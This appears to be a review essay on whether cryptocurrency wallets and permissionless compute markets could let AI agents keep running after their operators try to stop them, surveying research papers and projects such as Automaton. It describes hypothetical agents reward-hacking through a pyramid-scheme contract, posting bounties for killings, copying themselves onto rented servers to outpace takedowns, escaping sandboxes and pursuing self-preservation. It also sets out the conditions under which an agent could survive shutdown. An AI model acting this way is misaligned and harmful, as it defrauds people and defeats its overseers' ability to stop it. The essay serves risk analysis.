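# Cryptocurrency, decentralized compute markets and AI-controlled wallets outside operator control

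## What an agent would need to run without its operator

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it send messages, run code or move money. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can ordinarily change it or switch it off. In the past few years developers have begun to give agents cryptocurrency, which people can hold and send without a bank. The best-known case, a chatbot persona called Truth Terminal, ended up with a wallet worth more than a million dollars. Other companies have set up markets where independent owners rent out their computers, usually for cryptocurrency. An agent that had its own money and could use it to rent computers might in principle keep running after its operator wanted it stopped. Some researchers see this as a new threat to human control over AI, others think a wallet changes very little, and a smaller group wants to build such agents.

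Much of the disagreement comes from vagueness about what an agent needs to run and who supplies it. Both questions are easier to answer once the payment system is clear.

### How a blockchain payment works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers each keep. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), compares it to a bulletin board where people can post messages and read everyone else's, but nobody can take one down. The computers, called nodes, belong to separate owners who don't have to trust one another. The nodes follow a fixed procedure to agree on the order of the transactions. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the largest such networks.

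A payment starts from a private key, a secret number too large for anyone to guess. The payer's software computes a public key from it, and from the public key an address, a string of characters that serves as an account number. Someone who sees the address cannot work backward to the private key. To send money, the software writes a message with the sum and the recipient's address, and combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If someone changed even one digit of the sum, the check would fail.

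The software sends the signed message to the network. Each node that receives it checks the signature and confirms that the paying address holds the money. One node adds the payment to a new block of the record, along with other waiting payments. The other nodes verify the block and add it to their own copies, and after a short while the payment counts as final.

A cryptocurrency wallet is software or hardware that stores private keys, not coins, and uses them to sign transactions. Whoever has the private key can spend the money, and an owner who loses the only copy loses the money too. None of this requires a name, and a signature that a program computes by itself is as valid as one that a person authorises by pressing a button.

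A bank can often reverse a transfer sent to the wrong account, but no company has that power on a blockchain. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that halting or directing other people's transactions would require control of a majority of the nodes. They acknowledge some exceptions; Ethereum, for instance, has rolled back its record at least once. The networks also differ in reliability. Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, according to Allen and colleagues, while some other chains have stopped repeatedly.

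### Tokens, contracts and exchanges

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules, for example releasing a sum once two parties have both signed. In most cases nobody, including its author, can alter it after release, although some authors build in a way to change it. Every validating node has to repeat every step of the program, so the network charges a fee for each step, and heavy computation such as running a large language model has to happen elsewhere. An agent described as living on a blockchain therefore has its money and perhaps some of its rules there, while its model runs on ordinary computers.

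A token is a unit recorded by a smart contract, which keeps a list of addresses and their balances. Creating one takes little money and no permission. A memecoin is a token with no claim on any asset or income, whose price depends on attention. The issuer of a stablecoin promises to keep each token worth a fixed sum, usually one US dollar, and most issuers are companies with reserves at large banks. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that stablecoins are the main medium of exchange among agents, which need predictable prices. However, the two best-known issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens that other people hold, and sometimes do so to enforce sanctions.

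Most people turn tokens into ordinary money through an exchange, a company that trades one currency for another. Services that pay out ordinary money for tokens are called off-ramps. Regulated off-ramps must verify their customers' identities, a process often called KYC ("know your customer"), and they can refuse or halt a customer's transactions. Many also offer custodial wallets, in which the company holds the private keys and the customer has only a login. Marino and Juels point out that regulators, who have little control over the blockchain itself, focus on these firms.

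### Money, keys, a computer and a model

Take a simple agent that sells translations. Its operator rents a server from a cloud company and installs the agent's program there, together with a wallet. A customer sends a document and two dollars in stablecoins. The program passes the document to a language model, which an AI company runs on its own machines, and sends the translation back to the customer. Out of its takings the program pays the server rent and the AI company's charges. (Suppose that both suppliers accept stablecoins.)

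An agent's program and its model are separate. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law and institutions halt running machines, treats this distinction as central to any attempt to stop an agent. The model only produces output. If it outputs an instruction to pay the server bill, the program, which has access to the key, must still sign the payment. The two often run on different companies' computers, and stopping one leaves the other intact.

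Without money, the translation agent loses its server and its model when the next bills fall due. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for running without a sponsor as E(R) ≥ C, meaning that expected revenue over a chosen period must at least cover operating cost. That cost includes model calls, other tools, server rent, transaction fees and failed attempts. If revenue falls short, the agent needs the operator to make up the difference, and the operator can refuse. The stablecoin issuer can also freeze the balance, and customers can go elsewhere. A shortage of money is still the easiest failure to reverse, because anyone can send funds to a public address. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, goes too far in claiming that such an agent "does not die; it only goes bankrupt", because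 a donation will not bring back a program the cloud company has since deleted.

Whoever controls a wallet's private key can spend its money. In the simple set-up, the key sits in a file on the server, where the operator can copy it and empty the wallet within minutes. The cloud company could in principle do the same, because whoever controls the lowest layer of software on a machine can ordinarily read everything that runs above it. If the operator had chosen a custodial wallet, the wallet company would hold the key and could refuse to sign transactions.

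Other arrangements divide this power. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) describes schemes that split a key into shares held on different machines, which sign jointly without ever assembling the whole key. Developers can also put the money in a programmable account, where a smart contract limits what the agent may do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends such limits, including spending caps, lists of approved payees and emergency revocation. It argues that a plain private key suits autonomous software badly because it gives its holder unilateral control. Some designers instead restrict the operator, sealing the key inside protected hardware so that the operator cannot read it.

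The program also needs a computer to run on. The operator can log in and delete the program, or the cloud company can close the account. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point for an agent that already covers its own expenses, because shutting down the machine disables the agent however much money it has. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Wu recounts, Coinbase, Robinhood and several other trading platforms went down within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. A translation agent on the failed servers would have kept its money but been unable to spend it. Someone with a copy of the program and access to the key can start it again elsewhere, and a decentralized compute market might make it easier to find another computer.

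Finally, the AI company can cut off a customer or withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez relates that access returned in stages and that worldwide service resumed only on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. An agent that relied solely on those models would have stopped working, even though it still had its money, keys and server. An operator can avoid this by choosing an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and running it on rented hardware. The agent then depends more heavily on whoever rents out the hardware, because a capable model needs a far more powerful machine than the translation program does.

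Withdrawing any one of these things may not stop the agent completely. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds that a halt at each is partial. If the AI company stops answering the program's requests, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the server shuts down, the program can restart on another. None of these halts reverses a payment that has already gone through.

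### Three meanings of "outside operator control"

People apply this phrase, and looser ones such as "sovereign" and "unstoppable", to agents in very different positions. In the mildest case, an agent spends money without a person approving each payment. The translation agent does this from its first day, whenever it pays for a model call. Wu finds that such agents are already in use, most of them within preset limits on how much they can spend and what they can do. Their operators have given up very little control, since they can still tighten the limits, take back the money or turn off the server.

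An agent holds keys its operator lacks when the operator has no copy of the private key and no other way to make the account pay, such as an administrator's right in a programmable account. If the translation program had generated its key inside sealed hardware, the operator could not recover the money or sign in the agent's name. The operator could still turn off the server, and if the only copy of the key were on it, the money would be stuck for good. Split keys make the definition harder to apply, because an operator whose share is necessary but not sufficient still has considerable control. It can block every payment, though it cannot make one alone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reserves the word "sovereign" for agents whose deployers cannot extract their keys, but even in its design a human principal sets the objective and collects the surplus.

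An agent needs much more to survive an operator who is trying to stop it. An operator can ordinarily delete the program, cancel the accounts with the cloud company and the AI company, and withdraw whatever money is within reach. The agent survives if, after the operator has done all of this, it is still running or resumes without the operator's help. For that, it needs a supply of money, a usable key, a computer and a model that the operator cannot take away. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that rents new servers and installs itself on them persists when working copies appear faster than people remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

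Strictly speaking, an agent is outside operator control only if it can survive its operator's attempt to stop it. A cloud company, a stablecoin issuer or a court may still be able to stop such an agent. Allen and colleagues reserve the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down at all.

An agent can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. An operator might keep a copy of the key, empty the wallet, and still fail to stop copies of the program on machines that other people pay for. An agent with no money could survive if volunteers lent it computers. Sealing the key so that the operator cannot read it does not keep the agent running if the operator controls the server.

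### Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy

AI researchers and blockchain developers use the word "autonomous" differently. Allen and colleagues call the ability to act on perception, learning and experience, instead of following fixed rules, intelligence autonomy. They call resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown execution autonomy. The translation agent has a fair amount of intelligence autonomy, since it can cope with a badly scanned manual that no rule covers, but almost no execution autonomy, because its operator can turn it off. A smart contract that releases a fixed sum on a fixed date is very hard to stop but incapable of judgement.

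They argue that a wallet makes an agent no cleverer and no harder to shut down. It lets the agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but software can get that automation from conventional financial companies too. They acknowledge that blockchain payments are harder for an intermediary to block. Their argument holds for a wallet by itself, but it leaves open whether an agent could use the money to gain execution autonomy by paying for more computers in more places, which is what worries Qu and colleagues.

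An agent can have much more execution autonomy in some respects than in others, as an experiment in Suzuki's *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) shows. Suzuki put a small agent on a test version of Solana, another blockchain, and in August 2026 permanently gave up the power to change the smart contracts that govern it, so neither the developer nor the owner of the host computer can now rewrite those rules. The agent still depends on outside resources to keep running. Its neural network has only 416 weights, where a large language model has billions, but the computation still takes place on an ordinary computer, which sends the blockchain a cryptographic proof of each step. In the fullest version of the design, each step also needs a signature from a designated source of input data and a small payment from the agent's account, and the contract rejects further steps once the balance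 falls to 0.01 SOL, the Solana currency.

The agent advances only while the blockchain is running, the account stays above its minimum balance, someone produces the proofs and someone signs the inputs. In the runs Suzuki reports, the operator did the proving and the signing. The operator could also seize the agent, because the agent's private key was on the same host. Anyone could have topped up the account, but the agent would still have stopped if the operator had switched off the computer that produced the proofs.

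## The argument that cryptocurrency and open compute markets weaken human control

Suzuki's operator could have ended the experiment by switching off one computer, and most operators have the same power over their agents. Some researchers expect that power to shrink as agents gain access to money that no bank holds and to computers that anyone can rent. Marino and Juels, who first posted their position paper in July 2025, give the most detailed argument about money. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent might use the money to obtain computers, and Allen and colleagues ask what would happen if nobody could then shut the agent down. None of them claims that an agent has already escaped in this way.

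### Money without a bank

Governments control the use of money largely through banks, which have to identify their customers and can halt a suspicious transfer or freeze an account. An AI agent that pays through an ordinary account or card is subject to the same controls, and several payment companies already let agents pay this way. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency removes most of these controls because of four properties of blockchains.

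Sovereignty means that no institution can halt a payment or close an account. Immutability means that payments and most smart contracts are permanent. Pseudonymity means that the public record shows addresses instead of names, so an observer often cannot tell who controls an address, or even whether it is a person or an AI agent. Smart contracts also allow "trustless" transactions by paying out automatically once someone meets their conditions, so a buyer and a seller can do business even if they don't trust each other and could never go to court.

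The paper overstates sovereignty in claiming that accounts "can never be frozen", since it acknowledges elsewhere that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds.

Criminals have exploited these properties for years without AI. Agents would add speed and scale, since they can watch prices, wallets and contracts around the clock and react faster than people can. They would also add risks of their own. An agent might make a mistake that nobody could undo, such as sending money to the wrong address. A malicious operator might direct it to do harm. Or the agent might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent tasked with maximising reposts on a social network, which might learn that abusing people works best.

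Developers usually give agents access to cryptocurrency on purpose, using toolkits designed for this. But nobody has to approve a new wallet, so an agent might also learn to open one without being asked.

### The pyramid scheme

In their main example, an operator gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings. The agent works out that a pyramid scheme would do this well, writes a smart contract that pays early participants out of later participants' deposits, and puts it on a blockchain. The operator didn't ask for fraud but had failed to rule it out, and AI researchers call taking this kind of shortcut reward hacking. The scheme itself is realistic, because people have already run one, called Forsage, through a smart contract on Ethereum.

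If the agent had collected the deposits in a bank account, the bank could have frozen the account, identified its holder and perhaps returned some of the money. Marino and Juels describe three new kinds of harm that could follow without a bank.

They use "autonomy" to mean harm that nobody can prevent or reverse. The contract keeps accepting deposits even if the authorities object. An agent that is still running can keep withdrawing the proceeds and spend them on something else. The contract may continue to attract victims for years even if the operator has switched the agent off.

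Anonymity makes the agent hard to find. Investigators can read the contract and see its address but may not be able to trace it to the agent that wrote it. If they can't, they don't know which operator to contact or which server to shut down, and the agent can launch another scheme. Researchers also can't count such cases, because an agent's contract looks much like a person's.

Automaticity is how easily an agent can use smart contracts to get other people's help. In the scenario, the agent uses a prediction market to bet some of its profits on the deaths of political figures, then publishes a second contract that offers a reward for killing them. A killer would not have to trust the agent, or even know that it was an agent, and the offer might stand after the operator had shut the agent down. In a more ordinary case, an honest supplier who rents out computers through a smart contract may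 not know that the customer is an agent.

The assassination contract is much more speculative than the pyramid scheme, partly because a contract has no direct access to information about events in the world. Allen and colleagues think that language models could provide it by reading news reports and judging whether someone had carried out a task. Their example is a reward for tying a giant red balloon to the Washington Monument. Whoever runs the judging model can help prevent crimes by having it refuse requests that look criminal, but Allen and colleagues warn that somebody could set up a judging service without such safeguards.

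### Why access to money might count as a dangerous capability

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities a model could use to do great harm. Marino and Juels argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should count as one, because money is useful for almost any purpose. Agents that translate manuals, trade shares or campaign for a politician could all do more with a larger budget, so each has some reason to acquire money, even if its designers never mentioned it. Researchers call an intermediate aim like this an instrumental goal, and they call the tendency of very different agents to share such goals instrumental convergence. Self-preservation is another commonly shared goal, because an agent cannot finish its task once it is switched off.

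The argument applies even if an agent neither wants money for itself nor dislikes people. This makes the problem harder to contain, because a developer who has checked that an agent's final goal is harmless still has to worry about everything the agent might do to achieve it.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and explains how cryptocurrency could contribute to each. It treats the ability to gain resources as virtually the same as access to cryptocurrency. To self-replicate, evade human control or develop new AI, an AI agent would buy computing power. For the other five capabilities, which include political influence, cyberattacks and weapons, it would buy illicit goods or services. Each purchase depends on finding a seller who delivers. Computing power is the most plausible purchase because renting out a computer is legal and the owner need not know that the customer is an AI.

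METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has already tested for part of this by including the setup of a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could replicate itself. But a model cannot buy anything with an empty wallet. Marino and Juels equate access to cryptocurrency with the ability to gain resources, and do not address the harder question of where the money would come from.

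### Computers that anyone can rent

A cloud company can close an agent's account if it learns what the agent is doing. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper similar to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describes an alternative called permissionless compute, which anyone, including a smart contract, can buy without an account or the consent of a company or government. Some services already sell the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency on these terms, so the paper concludes that an agent can buy its own inference today. The agent would then not depend on one AI company for its model, but its own program would still need a computer to run on.

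Qu and colleagues describe how an agent might gain independence in stages. It begins as an ordinary tool whose operator supplies everything and can stop it at any time. Next it pays its own bills but still depends on one host. It then learns to rent more machines and copy its program, keys and memory onto them, so it can survive the loss of any one machine. In the final stage it can also rewrite its own code and strategies when platforms change their rules or try to block it. Cryptocurrency matters throughout because an agent has no legal identity and so cannot open a bank account.

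They assume that the agent keeps the goal its developer gave it. The developer can still lose control, because an agent told to maximise revenue may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, and by then the developer may be unable to stop it. A developer might accept this risk, they argue, because an agent that no platform can stop may be a better investment than one that loses money when platforms suspend accounts or change their terms. Other developers might release one as an experiment.

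Commercial motives could also preserve some control. A developer who shares one wallet with all the copies can cut off their funds by withdrawing the money, but loses both the income and this control if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer. In one of these, each copy keeps its own wallet and gives the developer part of its surplus, but the developer can no longer cut off its funds.

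As an agent spreads, more parties share responsibility for it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* lists model providers, makers of sealed hardware, compute networks and token holders, and asserts that none of them can stop the agent. This is overstated if it means that they are powerless, because the owner of a machine can always unplug it. A more defensible claim is that no single party can stop every copy.

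### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues see two ways an agent that nobody can shut down might arise. Someone could deliberately deploy one, perhaps maliciously. Or an agent that a company offers as a service could escape its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, and copy itself until it was fully autonomous. A wallet would help such an agent pay for machines, though it is not part of their definition.

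The two cases call for different responses. A company whose agent has escaped wants it stopped and can tell cloud companies and the police what the program looks like and which accounts it used. Someone who released an agent on purpose may refuse to help, or may have deliberately made themselves unable to help.

As evidence that the danger is growing, they cite METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace was increasing. They also report that models can copy themselves on a single machine but have not completed the whole process on outside infrastructure, where identity checks are a particular obstacle. Open compute markets matter to the argument because a market with no identity checks would remove that obstacle even if the models did not improve.

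The company that runs an ordinary platform can suspend an agent that misbehaves, but no company can do this on a decentralized network. Users can give an agent a bad reputation, but only after it has done some damage, and the agent's operator may be anonymous. Allen and colleagues therefore ask what technical and institutional means could reliably detect these agents and shut them down when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. They leave that question open, along with whether an agent could fully meet their definition, since several parties together might stop an agent that none could stop alone.

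### What the argument assumes

For an agent to escape its operator in the way these researchers fear, several things have to be true at once:

- The agent holds money that its operator cannot take back.
- It earns or receives enough to cover its costs, and any tokens it holds would fetch a reasonable price if it sold them.
- It can spend the money despite identity checks and freezes.
- Open markets rent out machines that can run a model good enough for the agent's work.
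- The agent can rent and set up those machines by itself, faster than people shut down its copies.
- Someone releases an agent to do this, or an agent comes to pursue it unasked.
- Companies, courts and governments with the power to interrupt it fail to do so in time.

The argument about irreversible harm assumes much less, because the agent does not have to keep running. The pyramid scheme could go on taking deposits even if the operator had emptied the agent's wallet and deleted its program the day after it launched the contract. Evidence that agents cannot yet support themselves is therefore a good reason to doubt that unstoppable agents are close, but it does little to rule out harm that continues after an agent is shut down.

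Qu and colleagues accept that agents struggle to earn a steady income, but argue that an agent need only be profitable in one narrow field, or some of the time, and that falling costs will make this easier. They also argue that intervention by cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that a few could still matter, as early malware and botnets did. This is a fair reply to the claim that such agents are impossible, but it does not show that people would be unable to find and remove the few that appeared.

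Marino and Juels call many of the opposing views reasonable. They concede that off-ramps can weaken both sovereignty and pseudonymity, that investigators can sometimes trace payments through the public record, and that immutability has exceptions. They also accept that fears about AI errors, misuse and misalignment may be exaggerated, or that researchers may learn to make agents safe. In either case, giving agents cryptocurrency would be less alarming.

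They argue that the new element is an agent that may err or be misaligned using money that no bank can stop, though they do not claim that fraud, money laundering or contract killing is itself new. The police can arrest a person who runs a pyramid scheme on a blockchain, even if nobody can delete the contract, and a bank can freeze the account if an agent runs the scheme through it. If an agent ran the scheme on a blockchain, from machines that nobody could identify, the authorities would have no account to freeze and, unless they could find the operator, nobody to arrest.

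## The argument that a wallet does not free an agent from its operator

Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often make the wallets sound as powerful as critics fear. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, promotes its AgentKit toolkit with the line "every AI Agent deserves a wallet", which Marino and Juels quote. Other projects claim that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" on its own, and is therefore autonomous. Allen and colleagues list this claim among five misconceptions and half-truths about AI and cryptocurrency, and think it confuses autonomy with automation.

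### Automation without autonomy

Suppose the translation agent had started without a wallet, and its operator had paid the bills by hand. Installing a wallet only automates those payments, so a bill due overnight no longer has to wait for the operator. The agent's model stays the same, so it translates no better and gains no intelligence autonomy. It also gains no execution autonomy, meaning resistance to tampering and shutdown, because its program stays on the same server, where the operator can delete it as easily as before.

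Automated payments are still useful. The early web had a code, 402 "Payment Required", for sites that wanted to charge small sums. Allen and colleagues explain that such payments never caught on because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can decide much faster, within limits that its user sets once. New protocols such as x402 let it pay as it browses, mostly in stablecoins. An agent might make thousands of these payments a day, but it would still stop running as soon as its operator closed the server account.

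Many products sold as agents don't offer automation. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed ten projects that offer AI agents for decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) and found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. One of them, TrueNorth, suggests trades and can help carry them out from the user's own wallet, but only with the user's approval. Another, Giza, has 30,000 agents, which also work through individual users' wallets. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason to distrust large counts of "autonomous" agents.

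*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, defines an autonomous financial agent more strictly. The software must run on a language model, keep assets or a means of payment over time, deal with outside systems such as payment networks, and plan and carry out transactions itself without a person approving each one. TrueNorth would not meet this definition. But the definition does not cover who can shut the agent down, so an agent could meet it and still be entirely under its operator's control.

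### Why the same survey warns of unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues claim only that a wallet is not enough to make an agent autonomous, which is consistent with their warning about agents that nobody can shut down. In their definition of an unstoppable agent, a wallet is optional, like a social media account. An agent that spread by breaking into other people's computers could be very hard to stop without ever spending any money.

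The survey's summary does list unstoppable agents among the risks of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. This is consistent with the argument that a wallet alone does not free an agent, since the danger lies in what the agent might buy with its money. A wallet would not free an agent that couldn't install itself on a rented machine.

The distinction between automation and autonomy is a good reply to the companies' marketing, but it does not answer Qu and colleagues, who worry about an agent that has a wallet, somewhere to rent computers and the skill to copy itself onto them. A reply to them must also address everything else such an agent would need.

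### Needing everything at once

An agent has to have money, a usable key, a computer and a model at the same time. If the losses are independent, its chance of lasting a given period is a product:

P(survives) = P(money) × P(key) × P(computer) × P(model)

Suppose an agent depends on four things, including its money and its key, and each has a 90% chance of lasting the year. The agent's chance of lasting the year is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A wallet that made the money and the key perfectly safe would raise this only to 0.9², or 81%.

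These invented figures overstate the agent's chance of survival because they treat each loss as an accident. An operator who wants to stop an agent will target whatever is easiest to take away. If the operator can certainly delete the program and no other copy exists, the agent's chance of survival is zero, however safe its money is.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the same objection to Automaton, a project that presents itself as self-sovereign AI. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news and data site, Buterin pointed out that Automaton runs on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic, and complained that the project encouraged people to think such dependence "can be put in a corner and ignored". Either company could refuse to serve Automaton, however much cryptocurrency the agent held.

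It is less clear whether a refusal would stop Automaton, which might switch to another supplier. The argument from dependence assumes that an agent cannot replace what it has lost, or at least not in time.

### When a substitute is quick to find

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 gives some evidence on this. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records the order arriving at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic announced the withdrawal the same day, so an agent that could use only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have had almost no warning.

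But Anthropic's other models kept working. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a notice from the content-management software company Cosmic, describes agents and workflows that moved automatically to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They stayed on it after Fable 5 returned unless the customer switched them back. Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing that does not rely on central suppliers, called the immediate disruption minor, partly because the withdrawn models were only days old. It was more troubled that a government could turn off a leading model for everyone overnight.

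Cosmic's experience shows that an agent can survive the loss of a model, but the circumstances were easy. The replacement came from the same supplier, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. An operator trying to stop them would close the whole Anthropic account, which would cut off access to Opus 4.8 too. To survive that, an agent would need a model from a supplier the operator had no power over, and a way to pay for it that the operator couldn't cancel.

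How hard a loss is to repair also depends on what the agent has lost. An agent that runs short of money can look for customers or donations until the next bill is due. An agent that loses its model can no longer work out how to respond. Its program can switch to another model only if its ordinary code already includes instructions for doing so, though a list of alternatives is easy to write. An agent that loses its server stops running, and needs a person to restart it unless a second copy is already running elsewhere.

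A lost key cannot be replaced, so the agent can only guard against loss beforehand, by backing up the key or splitting it. But each backup is another copy that the operator might find.

An agent without a model earns nothing, and it still has to pay rent on its server. If it has enough money for a week's rent, it has about a week to find another model before it loses the server too.

The argument from dependence therefore holds for the translation agent as its operator built it, with one server and one model account, both in the operator's name. It does not hold for an agent that already has copies on machines belonging to several unrelated owners, with a usable key and a choice of models for each copy. In the earlier calculation, giving the agent two independent suppliers for each need would cut the chance of losing supply for any one need from 10% to 1%, and raise the chance of survival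 to 0.99⁴, or about 96%. But two suppliers count as independent here only if no single party can cut off both, which is harder to arrange if a few companies own most of the powerful hardware.

Spare suppliers also cost money. A second server roughly doubles the rent, so an agent that can barely cover its expenses cannot afford the backup that would make it hard to stop. This is a difficulty for Qu and colleagues, whose agent has to pay for its spare copies out of what it earns. It matters less for an agent with a rich backer or a large windfall.

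### Agents that pay by card

Agents can also pay through ordinary finance, so if the ability to pay were enough to free an agent, cryptocurrency would not be the only concern. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents buy things with a customer's credit or debit card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. So far, only US subscribers to the Pro plan can use the wallet.

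*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The customer adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the customer reviews the items, the total and the choice of card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a payment token, which is a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, and is unrelated to cryptocurrency. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. The customer can still dispute the charge, for example if the goods are defective.

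This wallet holds no private keys, and the agent does not own what it spends. *SoK* still uses "digital wallet" for both such arrangements and cryptocurrency wallets, since each gives an agent a way to pay.

At launch, ChatGPT Wallet offers less automation than a simple cryptocurrency wallet, because a person approves every purchase. OpenAI expects customers eventually to let an agent make purchases without their approval, within limits on spending, categories or time. Even then, the customer could still revoke the agent's permission.

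The example supports Allen and colleagues' argument that automated payments do not require a blockchain. They add that cryptocurrency is little used for payments generally, and that its supporters need to measure its advantages for agents instead of just showing that it works.

### Cancelled cards and neutral payments

Defenders of cryptocurrency can reply that a card is much easier to take away than a wallet, because either the customer or the bank can cancel it. A card account also has to belong to a person or a company, whereas a blockchain address need not belong to anyone. Allen and colleagues themselves count this freedom from human ownership as one of cryptocurrency's attractions for agents.

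They also accept that blockchain payments can be neutral, meaning that the network treats an agent's payment the same as a person's. Card payments don't guarantee equal treatment. OpenAI warned at the launch that fraud-detection systems might decline legitimate purchases by agents, and that some websites might block agents unintentionally. Other companies block them deliberately. United Airlines had said two days before the launch that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Constantin reports that Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan also keep agents out.

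Cryptocurrency would solve only part of this problem. A fraud-detection system that declines an agent's card cannot stop a blockchain payment. But United could still block an agent from its website before any payment, even if the agent offered bitcoin. Neither the seller nor the company that issued the stablecoin has to be as neutral as the network that carries the payment.

The network's neutrality also helps the operator. An operator with a copy of the private key can empty the wallet, and the network will process that transfer just as it processed the agent's payments.

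## The argument for building agents that no one controls

An operator who can empty an agent's wallet can also rob anyone who has entrusted money to the agent. Some blockchain developers see this power as a flaw and try to remove it. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people who had worked on such agents and analysed ten recorded talks, two of which featured Buterin. They identify trust as the builders' main motive. One developer explained that people will put money into an agent that holds its own private keys because no person can "dump" its tokens (suddenly sell a large holding and leave everyone else with the loss).

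Hu and colleagues found their interviewees by emailing known developers and asking them for referrals, so the study is better evidence of why people build these agents than of how many others agree with them.

### Proof that an agent's words are its own

When a chatbot posts something remarkable, its followers can't tell whether a person wrote it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. A developer who promises not to interfere cannot prove it, because nobody can deliberately forget a password. The post argues that an AI without such proof is "just a sophisticated puppet". It introduces TEE_HEE, a chatbot whose passwords and private key are kept in sealed hardware that its makers cannot access.

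This is a good reason to stop people from speaking in an agent's name, but a weaker one for stopping them from switching it off. TEE_HEE's makers admit that they could unplug the one machine it runs on. If they did, TEE_HEE's followers would still know that the program wrote its earlier posts.

### Neutral infrastructure

Several of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed distrust any system that one company controls. They want agents that apply published rules to everyone, for example when a community gives out grants. One pointed out that an agent can keep carrying out a policy as people come and go, without anyone waking at 3 a.m. to sign a payment. Anyone can check the votes and payments on the blockchain. Hu and colleagues call the larger hope "intelligence as commons", meaning AI that a community shares and no company owns.

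But language models make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them. The protection that keeps a corrupt insider from changing an agent also keeps an honest developer from fixing it. A kill switch would help, but Hu and colleagues observe that it would restore the central control the builders wanted to remove.

Many builders compromise between full independence and operator control. One interviewee suggested a group of people who could jointly approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. Another had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, an experiment in breeding agents. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that Spore.fun's developers cannot terminate the agents, but both accounts may be true, since the switch works by a fixed rule. These compromises give up some neutrality, but a group that can only freeze an agent has much less opportunity to steal than an operator who holds its keys.

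### Evolution without a breeder

Some builders hope that agents will undergo open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing without a designer deciding in advance what they should become. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains the reasoning behind Spore.fun: agents compete, successful ones reproduce and weak ones disappear, so in theory they could test and refine ideas faster than people can. If a developer picked the survivors, the process would be selective breeding, and the developer might discard anything whose value was not yet obvious.

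The results depend on what the environment rewards. Spore.fun rewards a high token price, which depends largely on attention, so an agent that promotes itself well may outbreed one that does something useful. Hu and colleagues describe a similar pressure on agents with tokens, whose stories about themselves shift towards whatever attracts more investment.

### How Automaton works

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program that combines a wallet, a survival rule and self-copying. Its developer, Sigil Wen, announced it on 17 February 2026 as the first AI that could earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. Its documentation begins with the complaint that the most intelligent system ever built "cannot buy a $5 server". According to *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, Wen argues that models are already clever enough to do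 useful work, but a person still has to log in, hand over credentials or approve the payment.

A person starts an automaton by installing the program, naming the agent and writing its first instructions, which the project calls a genesis prompt. The program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, which issues an access key. The person can then add money.

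From then on, the program repeatedly sends a language model the agent's identity, its balance and a record of what has happened so far. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, registering a web domain or making a payment. The program carries out the action and includes the result in its next message. Between turns, a scheduled process called the heartbeat checks the agent's balance and the system's health.

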